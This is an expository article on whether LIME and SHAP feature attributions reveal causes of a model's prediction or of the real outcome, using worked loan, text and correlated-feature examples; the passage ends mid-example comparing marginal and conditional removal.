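# Do local feature attributions identify causes or only correlations?

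## Causes of a prediction and causes of an outcome

A local post-hoc attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving a score to each feature, or piece of information, that went into the prediction. The scores are calculated after training and leave the model unchanged. The best-known methods are LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, and SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. A bank can use such scores to tell an applicant why its software rated a loan as risky, and scientists use them to look for patterns in their data. In both settings, people may take a high score to mean that a feature is a cause. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean a cause of the model's prediction or a cause of the event that the model is meant to predict.

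A trained model is a function, f, whose settings a computer has adjusted so that its outputs fit past cases. Its inputs, called features, are quantities such as an applicant's age or savings, written x = (x₁, …, x_d) for one case. The prediction is the model's output, f(x). The outcome, Y, is what actually happens, such as whether the applicant repays. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a list of scores that divides the credit for f(x) among the features. The credit is relative to a reference value, often the model's average prediction, and in many methods the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and that reference.

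### A loan model with one input

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans using a single feature, the applicant's postcode. Half the applicants live in the north of the city and half in the south. In the north, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 30% in the south. Repayment depends only on income, with 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners repaying. Moving house does not change an applicant's income. Because the model does not receive income, its best prediction is the repayment rate for each postcode, which is 84% in the north (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) and 69% in the south.

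An input is a cause of the prediction if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the model's output. Postcode is a cause in this sense, because changing a northern applicant's postcode to a southern one lowers the prediction from 0.84 to 0.69. A cause of the outcome is a real-world quantity whose change would change the outcome the model is trying to predict, which here is repayment. Income is a cause of repayment, since raising a low earner's income increases the chance of repayment from 60% to 90%. Moving the same person across the city on the same income does not change that chance, so postcode is a cause of the prediction but not of the outcome.

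But region and income are each associated with both the prediction and the outcome. Northerners repay more often than southerners. High earners receive an average prediction of 0.80 and low earners 0.72. The model has no access to income, and the averages differ only because high earners are more likely to live in the north.

An attribution for a northern applicant would compare the prediction of 0.84 with the average prediction of 0.765 and assign the whole difference, +0.075, to postcode. This describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to take it as evidence that living in the north makes people repay, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

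A high score might help answer whether the feature drives the model's output, whether it is associated with the outcome, or whether it causes the outcome. The answers for the loan model follow.

| | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing it alone change the model's output? | Yes, by 0.15 | No, the model does not receive it |
| Is it associated with repayment? | Yes, 84% against 69% | Yes, 90% against 60% |
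| Does changing it change repayment? | No | Yes, by 30 percentage points |

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the questions exact by defining when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. A feature is functionally irrelevant if one could write f without it, either everywhere or in a small neighbourhood of the input under study. It is causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Statistical irrelevance can be marginal, meaning that the feature alone carries no information about Y, or conditional, meaning that it adds no information once the other features are known. Postcode is irrelevant to repayment only in the conditional sense, because it is informative alone but adds nothing for a lender who already knows the applicant's income. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that nobody should benchmark two methods against each other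 without first checking that both target the same notion of relevance.

A feature can affect a model's output even when it has no association with the outcome. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on 20 features of random noise to predict an outcome that was also noise, unrelated to any of them. Because there were few training cases, the model fitted chance patterns. Averaged SHAP scores correctly showed that its output depended on the features, though none of them helped predict new cases.

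### Why a correct score can leave the cause of the outcome open

The reason lies in what enters the calculation. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, set two formulas side by side. LIME and SHAP explain

f(x) − f_base,

the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction. A person who wants to know what to change in the world is after

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x],

the average difference, for cases with features x, between the outcome after one action and the outcome after another. Y does not occur in the first formula. It played its part earlier, during training, when the fitting process built into f whatever associations helped to predict it.

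Training does not inherently favor causal associations over other ones. *Feature salience* (2026) distinguishes a feature that causes the outcome, a feature that the outcome causes, and a feature that shares a cause with the outcome, and points out that a model can use all three equally well. For example, Molnar and colleagues generated data with five features, only two of which cause the outcome, and fitted a linear model, in which each coefficient is the change in the output per unit change in one input. The five coefficients were 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. The model accounted for 94% of the variation in the outcome, but the sizes of its coefficients do not show which two features are the causes.

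Even together, accurate predictions and a faithful explanation do not show that the features behind a prediction cause the outcome. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, whether or not that reliance is sensible. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that a reliability check compares predictions with outcomes and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon works. The loan model passes both checks because its predicted rates are correct for each postcode and its attribution is faithful.

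### Observing a value and setting it

Researchers who study cause and effect draw their assumptions as a causal graph. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. In the loan example, one arrow runs from income to postcode, because richer people can afford to live in the north, and another runs from income to repayment. No arrow runs from postcode to repayment.

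The graph matters because observing a variable's value differs from setting it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, illustrates the difference with a shop. The shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. It can't learn from those records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because earlier price rises happened in other circumstances, and customers may have been responding to those circumstances too. Pearl writes P(Y | X = x) for the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its distribution after someone sets X to x. On the graph, this "do-operator" deletes every arrow pointing into X, because X's usual causes no longer determine its value, and leaves the other arrows in place.

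The two quantities part company when there is a confounder, a common cause of the two variables. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example: motivated people may be likelier to enrol and also likelier to find work whether or not they enrol, so that graduates of a useless programme could still do better than everyone else. If the analyst has measured the confounder Z, and no other common cause is at work, the remedy is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population:

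P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Income is the confounder in the loan example, and 55% of all applicants have high incomes. Setting everyone's postcode to the north gives a repayment rate of 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.765. Setting it to the south gives the same rate, so the observed 15-point gap between the postcodes disappears.

A collider is the opposite arrangement, a common effect of two variables. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. On average glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes. But take a reading of 125: a patient who ate nothing probably has the disease, while for one who ate 100 units the meal alone accounts for the figure. Among patients with the same reading, then, a bigger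 breakfast goes with less diabetes. A model that receives both quantities does well to exploit this, and breakfast can earn a score that looks like a health benefit. (Statisticians call a feature that helps in this way a suppressor variable.)

A spurious feature is one that predicts the outcome in the training data but does not affect it. Postcode is spurious in the loan example. A record of letters from a debt collector would be too, because the letters follow a missed payment and do not cause it.

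Whether a non-causal feature scores high depends partly on which other features the model receives. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) generated data from five small causal graphs, trained a model on each and computed its SHAP scores. An effect of the outcome and a collider both scored high. A feature linked to the outcome only through a confounder scored low because the model also received the confounder. Postcode would have scored low for the same reason if the lender had supplied income. A feature that does cause the outcome can also score low. In a chain where X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes Y, X₁ scored low because X₂ already gave the model all the information it needed, even though changing X₁ would have had a large effect on Y.

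### What data alone cannot settle

Even a large dataset is not enough on its own to reveal the right graph. In the loan example, the arrow between postcode and income could point the other way with every number unchanged, because the north has better employers and people who move there come to earn more. Postcode would then cause income, which causes repayment. This graph fits the lender's records exactly as well as the original, since the proportions of rich and poor in each postcode and their repayment rates are the same. But moving an applicant from south to north would raise the chance of repayment from 69% to 84% under the new graph, whereas it would not change the chance under the original. Wang and colleagues call such graphs Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same pattern of statistical independence. Observations alone cannot tell them apart unless the analyst assumes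 something more about the form of the relationships.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for any system of causal mechanisms, there is another that generates the same observational data but responds differently to at least one intervention. More observational data would not help distinguish the two systems, because both would generate the same data. An attribution method has the same limit, since it works from a model and perhaps the model's training data.

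Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, but it requires something besides passive observation. This can be a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, background knowledge in the form of a graph, or an assumption about the mathematical form of the mechanisms. Flaxman and colleagues supplied many such assumptions at once by training a network on simulated systems with known effects, so that it could estimate effects from observational tables. On new simulated systems with linear mechanisms, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true effects. The correlation was 0.74 when the systems contained hidden confounders. Where several causal systems fit a table equally well, the method in theory approaches an average of their effects, weighted by how common each kind of system was in the training simulations, so its answer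 depends on the simulations as well as the data.

### Setting an input

Questions about the model are much easier to answer, because anyone who can run the model can experiment on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize this by giving every feature two variables, one for the true property of the person or object and one for the corresponding input to the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, with a causal arrow from the property to the input. Setting the input directly removes that arrow. For example, an experimenter can enter a different age for an applicant and run the model again, even though nobody can change the applicant's actual age.

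On this picture the causal graph of the model is known in advance. The inputs cause the output, and how the real properties cause one another makes no difference. If T is a set of inputs and the experimenter fixes them at x_T, the expected output is

E[output | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs X_rest keep the joint distribution that they have in the data as a whole. Every quantity on the right is available to someone who has the model and a sample of inputs.

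Changing one input while holding the others fixed also separates the effects of correlated features. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed measures of how strongly each input influences a system's output. For example, when a removal firm uses software to help it hire, sex and the ability to lift heavy weights may be correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Changing the recorded sex while leaving the recorded lifting ability alone can show whether the software discriminates, which the correlations cannot show.

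This distinction also resolves a conflict in terminology. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the change in a prediction after a change of input "inherently association", whereas Janzing and colleagues treat it as the effect of an intervention. Both are right, because they are describing different effects. Changing the input is an intervention that causes the program's output to change. For the outcome in the world, however, that change reflects only an association that f learned in training, and Cheng and colleagues work out the further conditions under which it would also identify a direct cause. The main obstacle they discuss is unobserved features, and the loan model has this problem because it never receives income.

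## How LIME and KernelSHAP compute feature scores

LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, score the features of a single input by making many altered copies of it, running the model on each copy, and fitting a linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the scores. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each copy in the fit.

### What LIME switches on and off

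*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it works on any model that returns a number, such as the probability of a class.

The scores can refer to features other than those the model uses. A text model may turn each word into a long string of numbers that a reader can't interpret. LIME instead describes a text by a list of zeros and ones, z = (z₁, …, z_d), where each position records whether one of the original words is present. The original text has a one in every position. Any other list is a mask whose zeros mark the words to remove.

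How LIME removes a feature depends on the kind of data. For text, the standard program randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For images, it first divides the picture into patches of similar colour. Each patch then has an equal chance of being kept or replaced, and the program fills a replaced patch with its average colour unless the user picks another (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

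Tables are harder because a number such as an applicant's income can't be absent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME divides each numerical column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The mask has a one wherever the new value falls in the same bin as the original. LIME fills each column separately, so columns that are highly correlated in the data are unrelated in the copies.

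For tabular data, a feature's LIME score therefore applies to a range of values. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) give the example of a feature with the value 4, in a bin that runs from 2 to 7. Its score describes the effect of being between 2 and 7 compared with being outside that range. They also found that the random draw inside each bin explains some of the variation between repeated runs of LIME. Earlier researchers had noticed this variation but had not found its source.

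### Fitting the surrogate model

After running the model on each copy, LIME gives the copy a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the original:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²).

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, the distance depends only on the share of words removed. With the default bandwidth that Mardaoui and Garreau report, a three-word text has a weight of 1 when intact, 0.76 with one word missing, 0.24 with two missing, and 0.0003 with all three missing.

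LIME then looks for a surrogate model g, a simple formula that imitates f near the original input. It chooses the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]².

Here f(z) is the model's output for the copy with mask z. The first term, L, is the loss, which adds up the squared differences between the model's output and the surrogate's, each multiplied by the copy's weight. A surrogate with a low loss closely matches the model on the copies that resemble the original.

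The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. In the original paper, the surrogate is linear, with one coefficient per word or patch. The penalty is zero if at most K coefficients are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K nonzero scores. Without this limit, a long document would produce hundreds of scores, too many to read.

Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing a vast number of possible sets, so Ribeiro and colleagues first run Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients. A large enough penalty makes every coefficient zero, and lowering it lets features into the formula a few at a time until there are K. Because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients of the selected features, LIME keeps only the selection and recalculates the coefficients by weighted least squares, which means minimising L alone.

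Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of this design. A list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the model responds to the tint of the whole picture. And a short linear formula will not approximate the model well if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the copies and showing the result to the user.

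### A three-word example

Suppose a company uses a model to estimate the probability that a message is a complaint, and the message is "refund please now". The three words have masks z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the model computes

f = 0.1 + 0.6·z₁ + 0.2·z₁·z₃.

The word "refund" adds 0.6 to the model's output. "Now" adds 0.2, but only if "refund" is also there. "Please" has no effect. The output for the full message is 0.9.

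With three words there are only eight masks, so it is possible to run them all. Suppose that they all have equal weight and that the surrogate may use all three words. Each word is then present in half of the masks, in every combination with the other two, and least squares reduces to a comparison of averages. The coefficient of a word is the model's average output when the word is present minus its average output when the word is absent. (Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent formula for images when the bandwidth is very large, which makes all the weights equal.)

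For "refund" the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, so its score is 0.7. For "now" they are 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is 0.1. For "please" both are 0.45, so its score is 0. The fitted surrogate is g = 0.05 + 0.7·z₁ + 0.1·z₃.

| Words kept, with or without "please" | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "refund" nor "now" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Only "now" | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Only "refund" | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| "Refund" and "now" | 0.90 | 0.85 |

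The surrogate is wrong by 0.05 everywhere, because a formula that adds a fixed amount for each word can't represent an effect that occurs only when two words appear together. Least squares splits that effect evenly between the two words.

Now suppose that "refund" and "please" always occurred together in the training data. The two words then predict complaints equally well, and no statistical analysis of the messages could separate them. LIME still gives "please" a score of 0 because it masks the words separately, which breaks the correlation. It runs the model on "refund now" and "please now", and only removing "refund" changes the output.

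The model could just as well have learned to rely on "please" and ignore "refund", though, while making the same predictions for every training message. LIME would then have given "please" the score of 0.7, which would also have been right about that model. Neither result would show which word, if either, has anything to do with why customers complain.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP's scores are Shapley values. Let D be the set of all d features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

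φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes as the features arrive one by one, taken over every order of arrival.

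In the complaint example, "refund" adds 0.8 if "now" is already there and 0.6 if it is not. Each case occurs in half of the six orders in which the words can be added, so the Shapley value of "refund" is 0.7. The word "now" adds 0.2 if "refund" is already there and nothing if it is not, so its value is 0.1. The word "please" never adds anything, so its value is 0. These values are the same as the coefficients of the equally weighted regression.

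Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that a regression like LIME's can produce Shapley values for any model. KernelSHAP uses the same squared loss without a complexity penalty, and gives a mask that keeps the features in S the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of different sets of that size. The formula gives an infinite weight to the mask that keeps nothing and to the mask that keeps everything. In practice this means that the surrogate has to match the model exactly at those two points, so the scores add up to the difference between the full prediction and the output with every feature removed.

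With three words, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. The regression again gives 0.7, 0 and 0.1, but the intercept is 0.1 instead of 0.05, so the surrogate's output for the full message is exactly 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this match with the model's output local accuracy. They proved that, for a given definition of removing a feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that an absent feature scores zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy or consistency.

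The two weightings differ greatly when there are more features. With ten words, LIME's text kernel gives a weight of 0.98 to a copy missing one word and 0.02 to a copy missing nine. KernelSHAP gives both copies a weight of 0.1, and gives 0.0014 to a copy that keeps five words. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original, while KernelSHAP gives the most to copies that either keep only one feature or remove only one.

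A linear surrogate can exactly match a model that only adds up separate effects of its features, so the choice of weighting matters only when features interact. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared the Shapley weighting with LIME's exponential kernel and found that they credited non-linear effects to features quite differently. In the complaint example, weighting all eight masks by LIME's text kernel gives scores of 0.754, 0.002 and 0.154. The word "now" scores higher than before because LIME gives the most weight to copies near the full message, where removing "now" usually lowers the model's output by the full 0.2.

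Even an equally weighted regression stops matching Shapley values once three features have to act together. If the model outputs 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise, the regression gives each word 1/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1. All these scores describe the same model correctly in some sense, but they measure a word's contribution in slightly different ways when its effect depends on other words.

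To score features in a table, KernelSHAP requires a value for v(S) when some columns are missing, but most models can't run with missing columns. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the values in S, but treat the features as independent when calculating it. KernelSHAP therefore keeps the applicant's values for the columns in S and fills the other columns with values from other rows. In this method, called marginal removal, the replacements don't depend on the values that stay. Conditional removal draws replacements that are likely given those values, so it can produce different scores when features are correlated.

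The number of masks doubles with each extra feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so KernelSHAP samples masks at random, with probability proportional to their weights. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on a single prediction from census income data. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs, with hardly any systematic bias. Pairing each mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features the first removes, reduced that variation considerably. An analyst who sees KernelSHAP scores change between runs can usually fix this by sampling more masks.

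### What LIME recovers from simple models

Nobody knows what the right explanation of a complex model would be, so Garreau and von Luxburg studied how LIME explains models that people can already understand. They reasoned that a method that fails on these models should not be trusted on a neural network. They proved that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of altered copies of the input grows, and they derived a formula for those values.

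Suppose the model is linear, so that feature j contributes λⱼ·xⱼ to the output. With LIME's default settings for tabular data, the score of feature j is λⱼ times the difference between the typical value in the bin that contains the original input and the mean of the typical values in the other bins. KernelSHAP's score is λⱼ·(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) if the features are independent. Both scores are therefore proportional to the model's own coefficient, λⱼ.

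They also proved that, for any model with bounded outputs, a feature the model never uses scores zero, apart from sampling noise. They confirmed this on a non-linear model of wine quality that did not use six of its inputs. Because LIME generates each feature's values separately, an unused feature cannot get a score from its correlation with an important one.

The results for text are similar. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models whose input for each word is a number that is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. A word's score is about 1.36 times the product of this number and the word's coefficient in the model. They also examined a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". These three words scored high, and the other words in the review scored close to zero. Irrelevant words do not always score exactly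 zero, as the 0.002 for "please" shows.

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 when all the pixels of a given shape are bright. If the shape lies inside one patch, that patch scores 1 and the others score 0. If it extends over p patches, each of them scores about 1/2^(p−1) at a large bandwidth. For example, if the shape extends over two patches, each scores about 1/2, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape.

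These results are good evidence that LIME finds the inputs that a simple model relies on, but the sizes of the scores are less reliable. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME and applied it to the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. The eight other features, which the model ignored, correctly scored about zero. But x₁ scored 11.4 and x₂ only −4.1, although their coefficients are equal in size. Each score is proportional to the feature's coefficient, but the constant of proportionality differs between features because it depends on where the input's value for that feature falls within the data.

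### Settings that hide a feature or change its sign

Garreau and von Luxburg then changed only the bandwidth, from 1 to 0.53. The score of x₁ stayed clearly non-zero, but the score of x₂ vanished, even though x₂ makes up half of the model's formula.

In LIME's default program, changing the number of bins can push a linear model's scores to nearly zero, though changing the bandwidth can't. Garreau and von Luxburg generated ten features, each with values spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained a linear model at a point near the centre. The scores were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature, but all ten dropped to nearly zero with five.

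The formula above explains why. With four bins, the typical values are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A feature whose value is 1 falls in the third bin, and the other three typical values average about −0.8, so the score is about 3.3 times the coefficient. With five bins, the typical values are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same feature now falls in the middle bin, where the typical value is 0, and the other four also average 0, so the score is zero whatever the coefficient.

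A similar problem arises with images. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a patch can be important to the model and still score close to zero if it already resembles the colour that replaces it, because the replacement then barely changes the image.

For nonlinear models, changing the bandwidth can even reverse the sign of a score. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one review scored negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on German credit data with 1,000 cases and 20 features. A slight change of bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that the affected coefficients can be large enough to appear among the few that a user sees, though a reversal matters little if the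 coefficient is close to zero.

They recommend a large bandwidth, which avoids the region where scores shrink and flip, and consider LIME's default for tables satisfactory. However, a large bandwidth makes the explanation less local. Under that default, a copy that differs from the original in the bin of every column still has 51% of the weight of a copy that differs in none, so a feature's score depends on the model's behaviour across most of the table.

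Two recent experiments indicate that checking how well the surrogate fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, is not enough to spot bad settings. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that different ways of sampling the copies changed LIME's coefficients and the ranking of features without a comparable change in how well the surrogate approximated the model on new points. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that sorting numerical features into bins changed LIME's scores while its measure of fit stayed almost constant. Two linear formulas can approximate a curved function about equally well and still give the features different scores.

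### Models that divide the input space into regions

Decision trees and random forests divide the inputs into rectangular regions and give the same output throughout each region. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME can give misleading scores for such models. They trained a tree on two features to imitate a function that is flat except for one bump, then used LIME to explain the tree's output at points far from the bump. One feature still scored high at points in the same bin as the bump for that feature, although the function was flat around them.

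For example, suppose a model outputs 1 (loan approved) only if both income and savings are in the top quarter. An applicant has a top-quarter income but bottom-quarter savings, so the output is 0. If LIME weights all copies equally, income scores +0.25, because a quarter of the copies with a top-quarter income also have top-quarter savings and get a 1, while all copies with a lower income get a 0. Savings score only −0.08.

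These scores rank income and savings in the wrong order by the definition of a cause of the prediction. Changing this applicant's income while keeping savings fixed would never change the output, but raising savings to the top quarter would change it from 0 to 1. With applicants spread evenly over the sixteen combinations of bins, KernelSHAP gives −0.16 for savings and +0.09 for income. This order is more sensible, but income still gets a nonzero score.

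This happens because both methods average over copies in which other features change too. A positive score for income makes sense as a comparison with the average applicant, because approval requires a high income, but it is misleading as advice about what would happen if only this applicant's income changed. *Regional Explanations* found non-zero LIME scores for a feature that its test model used for some inputs but not for the ones being explained. This is consistent with the earlier analysis, because the proof that unused features score zero covers only features that the model never uses.

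### Why the scores are about the prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP set the masks at random or by a fixed rule, so when changing a mask changes the output, a confounder cannot be the cause. A score that stays similar under different settings is therefore evidence of a feature's causal effect on the model's output, averaged over many interventions.

If two models always give the same outputs, LIME and KernelSHAP assign them the same scores, apart from sampling noise, whether their training data reflected real causes or accidents of data collection.

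Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of such an accident. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The scores correctly identified the words that drove the predictions but did not mark them as spurious. The researchers recognised the problem only because they already knew that such words have nothing to do with either subject.

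## Theory: removing one feature when features are correlated

Every Shapley-based score depends on a rule for replacing missing features, because most models can't run with empty columns. Sarpong and Commey think this rule is often the most consequential choice in the method.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to replace it with a fixed value such as zero, but the scores then depend on arbitrary choices in how the data are coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that receives a man's height, weight and gender. If 0 stands for men, replacing his gender with zero changes nothing, so gender scores 0. If 1 stands for men, gender scores −10, although the model makes the same predictions.

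The two most common rules average the output over many replacement values instead. Let S be the set of kept features, x_S their values in the case under study, and X_rest the missing features. Marginal removal draws the missing features from the data as a whole:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Conditional removal draws them only from cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S].

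*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) mentions a model that receives a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Suppose half the people in the data have a licence, and the prediction being explained is for a 15-year-old. When the licence feature is removed, marginal removal runs the model on a 15-year-old with a licence half the time. Conditional removal never does, because no 15-year-old in the data has one.

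Marginal and conditional removal give the same scores if the features are independent. Researchers disagree about whether SHAP should keep using marginal removal when features are correlated or switch to the conditional formula that Lundberg and Lee meant it to approximate.

### A feature that the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them:

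f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average output is 1/2, and the output for the case (1, 1) is 1, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference of 1/2.

| Features kept | Expected output, conditional removal | Expected output, marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
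| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different results only when x₂ is kept and x₁ is missing. Conditional removal averages the output over cases where x₂ is 1. Since x₁ is also 1 in all of these cases, the expected output is 1. Marginal removal draws x₁ from all the data, so the expected output stays at 1/2.

With conditional removal, x₂ therefore contributes 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The same is true of x₁. With marginal removal, x₁ contributes 1/2 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

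Shapley's rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing applies to the function v, not to the model f. Under conditional removal, v changes when x₂ is added, so giving x₂ credit does not violate the rule, even if f ignores x₂.

The features do not have to be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld considers a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The conditional score of x₁ is

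φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores x₁, so that β₁ = 0, x₁'s score is still ρβ₂x₁/2. For example, let β₂ = 1, ρ = 0.5, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The model's output is average because x₂, the only feature it uses, is average. Conditional removal still gives +0.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂, because someone who knew only that x₁ was high would expect x₂ to be high too. Marginal removal gives both features 0.

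### Marginal removal as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional removal confuses observing an input with setting it. Observing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because it implies that x₁ is also 1. Setting x₂ to 1 gives no information about x₁ and has no effect on the program's output. An attribution is supposed to describe the program, so in their view only the effect of setting an input should count.

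Marginal removal measures this effect because its formula gives the expected output after an experimenter fixes the inputs in S. The other inputs stay correlated with one another, so replacement values for several removed columns should come from the same row.

On this argument, SHAP's approximation was already the right quantity, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional formula made it worse. The SHAP software now partly reflects this view. According to its documentation, which cites Janzing and colleagues as the justification, the explainer for tree models uses marginal removal by default when the user supplies a background dataset. Without one, the explainer uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the tree.

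Rozenfeld adds that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. When x₁ is kept, the rule adjusts x₂ as if x₁ caused it, and when x₂ is kept, it adjusts x₁ as if the causation ran the other way. For two features, the conditional score is exactly the average of the scores that an analyst would get by assuming each direction in turn. (Methods such as the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) use a causal graph supplied by the analyst instead.)

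### The case against marginal removal

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend the conditional formula in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They note that features in real data are very rarely independent and warn that KernelSHAP can give completely wrong answers when they are not, even for a linear model. They also argue that, for someone who knows only the features in S, the conditional expectation is the guess of the model's output with the smallest average squared error. In the two-column example, someone who knows that x₂ is 1 can be certain that the output is 1, but the marginal formula gives 1/2.

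They tested their methods on simulated data with three features and a linear model. The original KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of their alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. However, they measured accuracy against exact conditional Shapley values, so they assumed that these were the right target.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same problem, but in favor of marginal removal. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Marginal removal produces this score for any linear model, so it was bound to do well. Both sets of experiments test how well a method computes a chosen quantity, so they can't show which quantity is the right one.

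A more serious objection is that marginal removal runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the two-column example, it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the columns are always equal in the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues call this "garbage-in-garbage-out" in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Training only shapes a model's behaviour on inputs that resemble the training data, so its outputs on other inputs may be meaningless.

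To see how much this can matter, compare f = x₁ with another model:

g(x₁, x₂) = 11x₁ − 10x₂.

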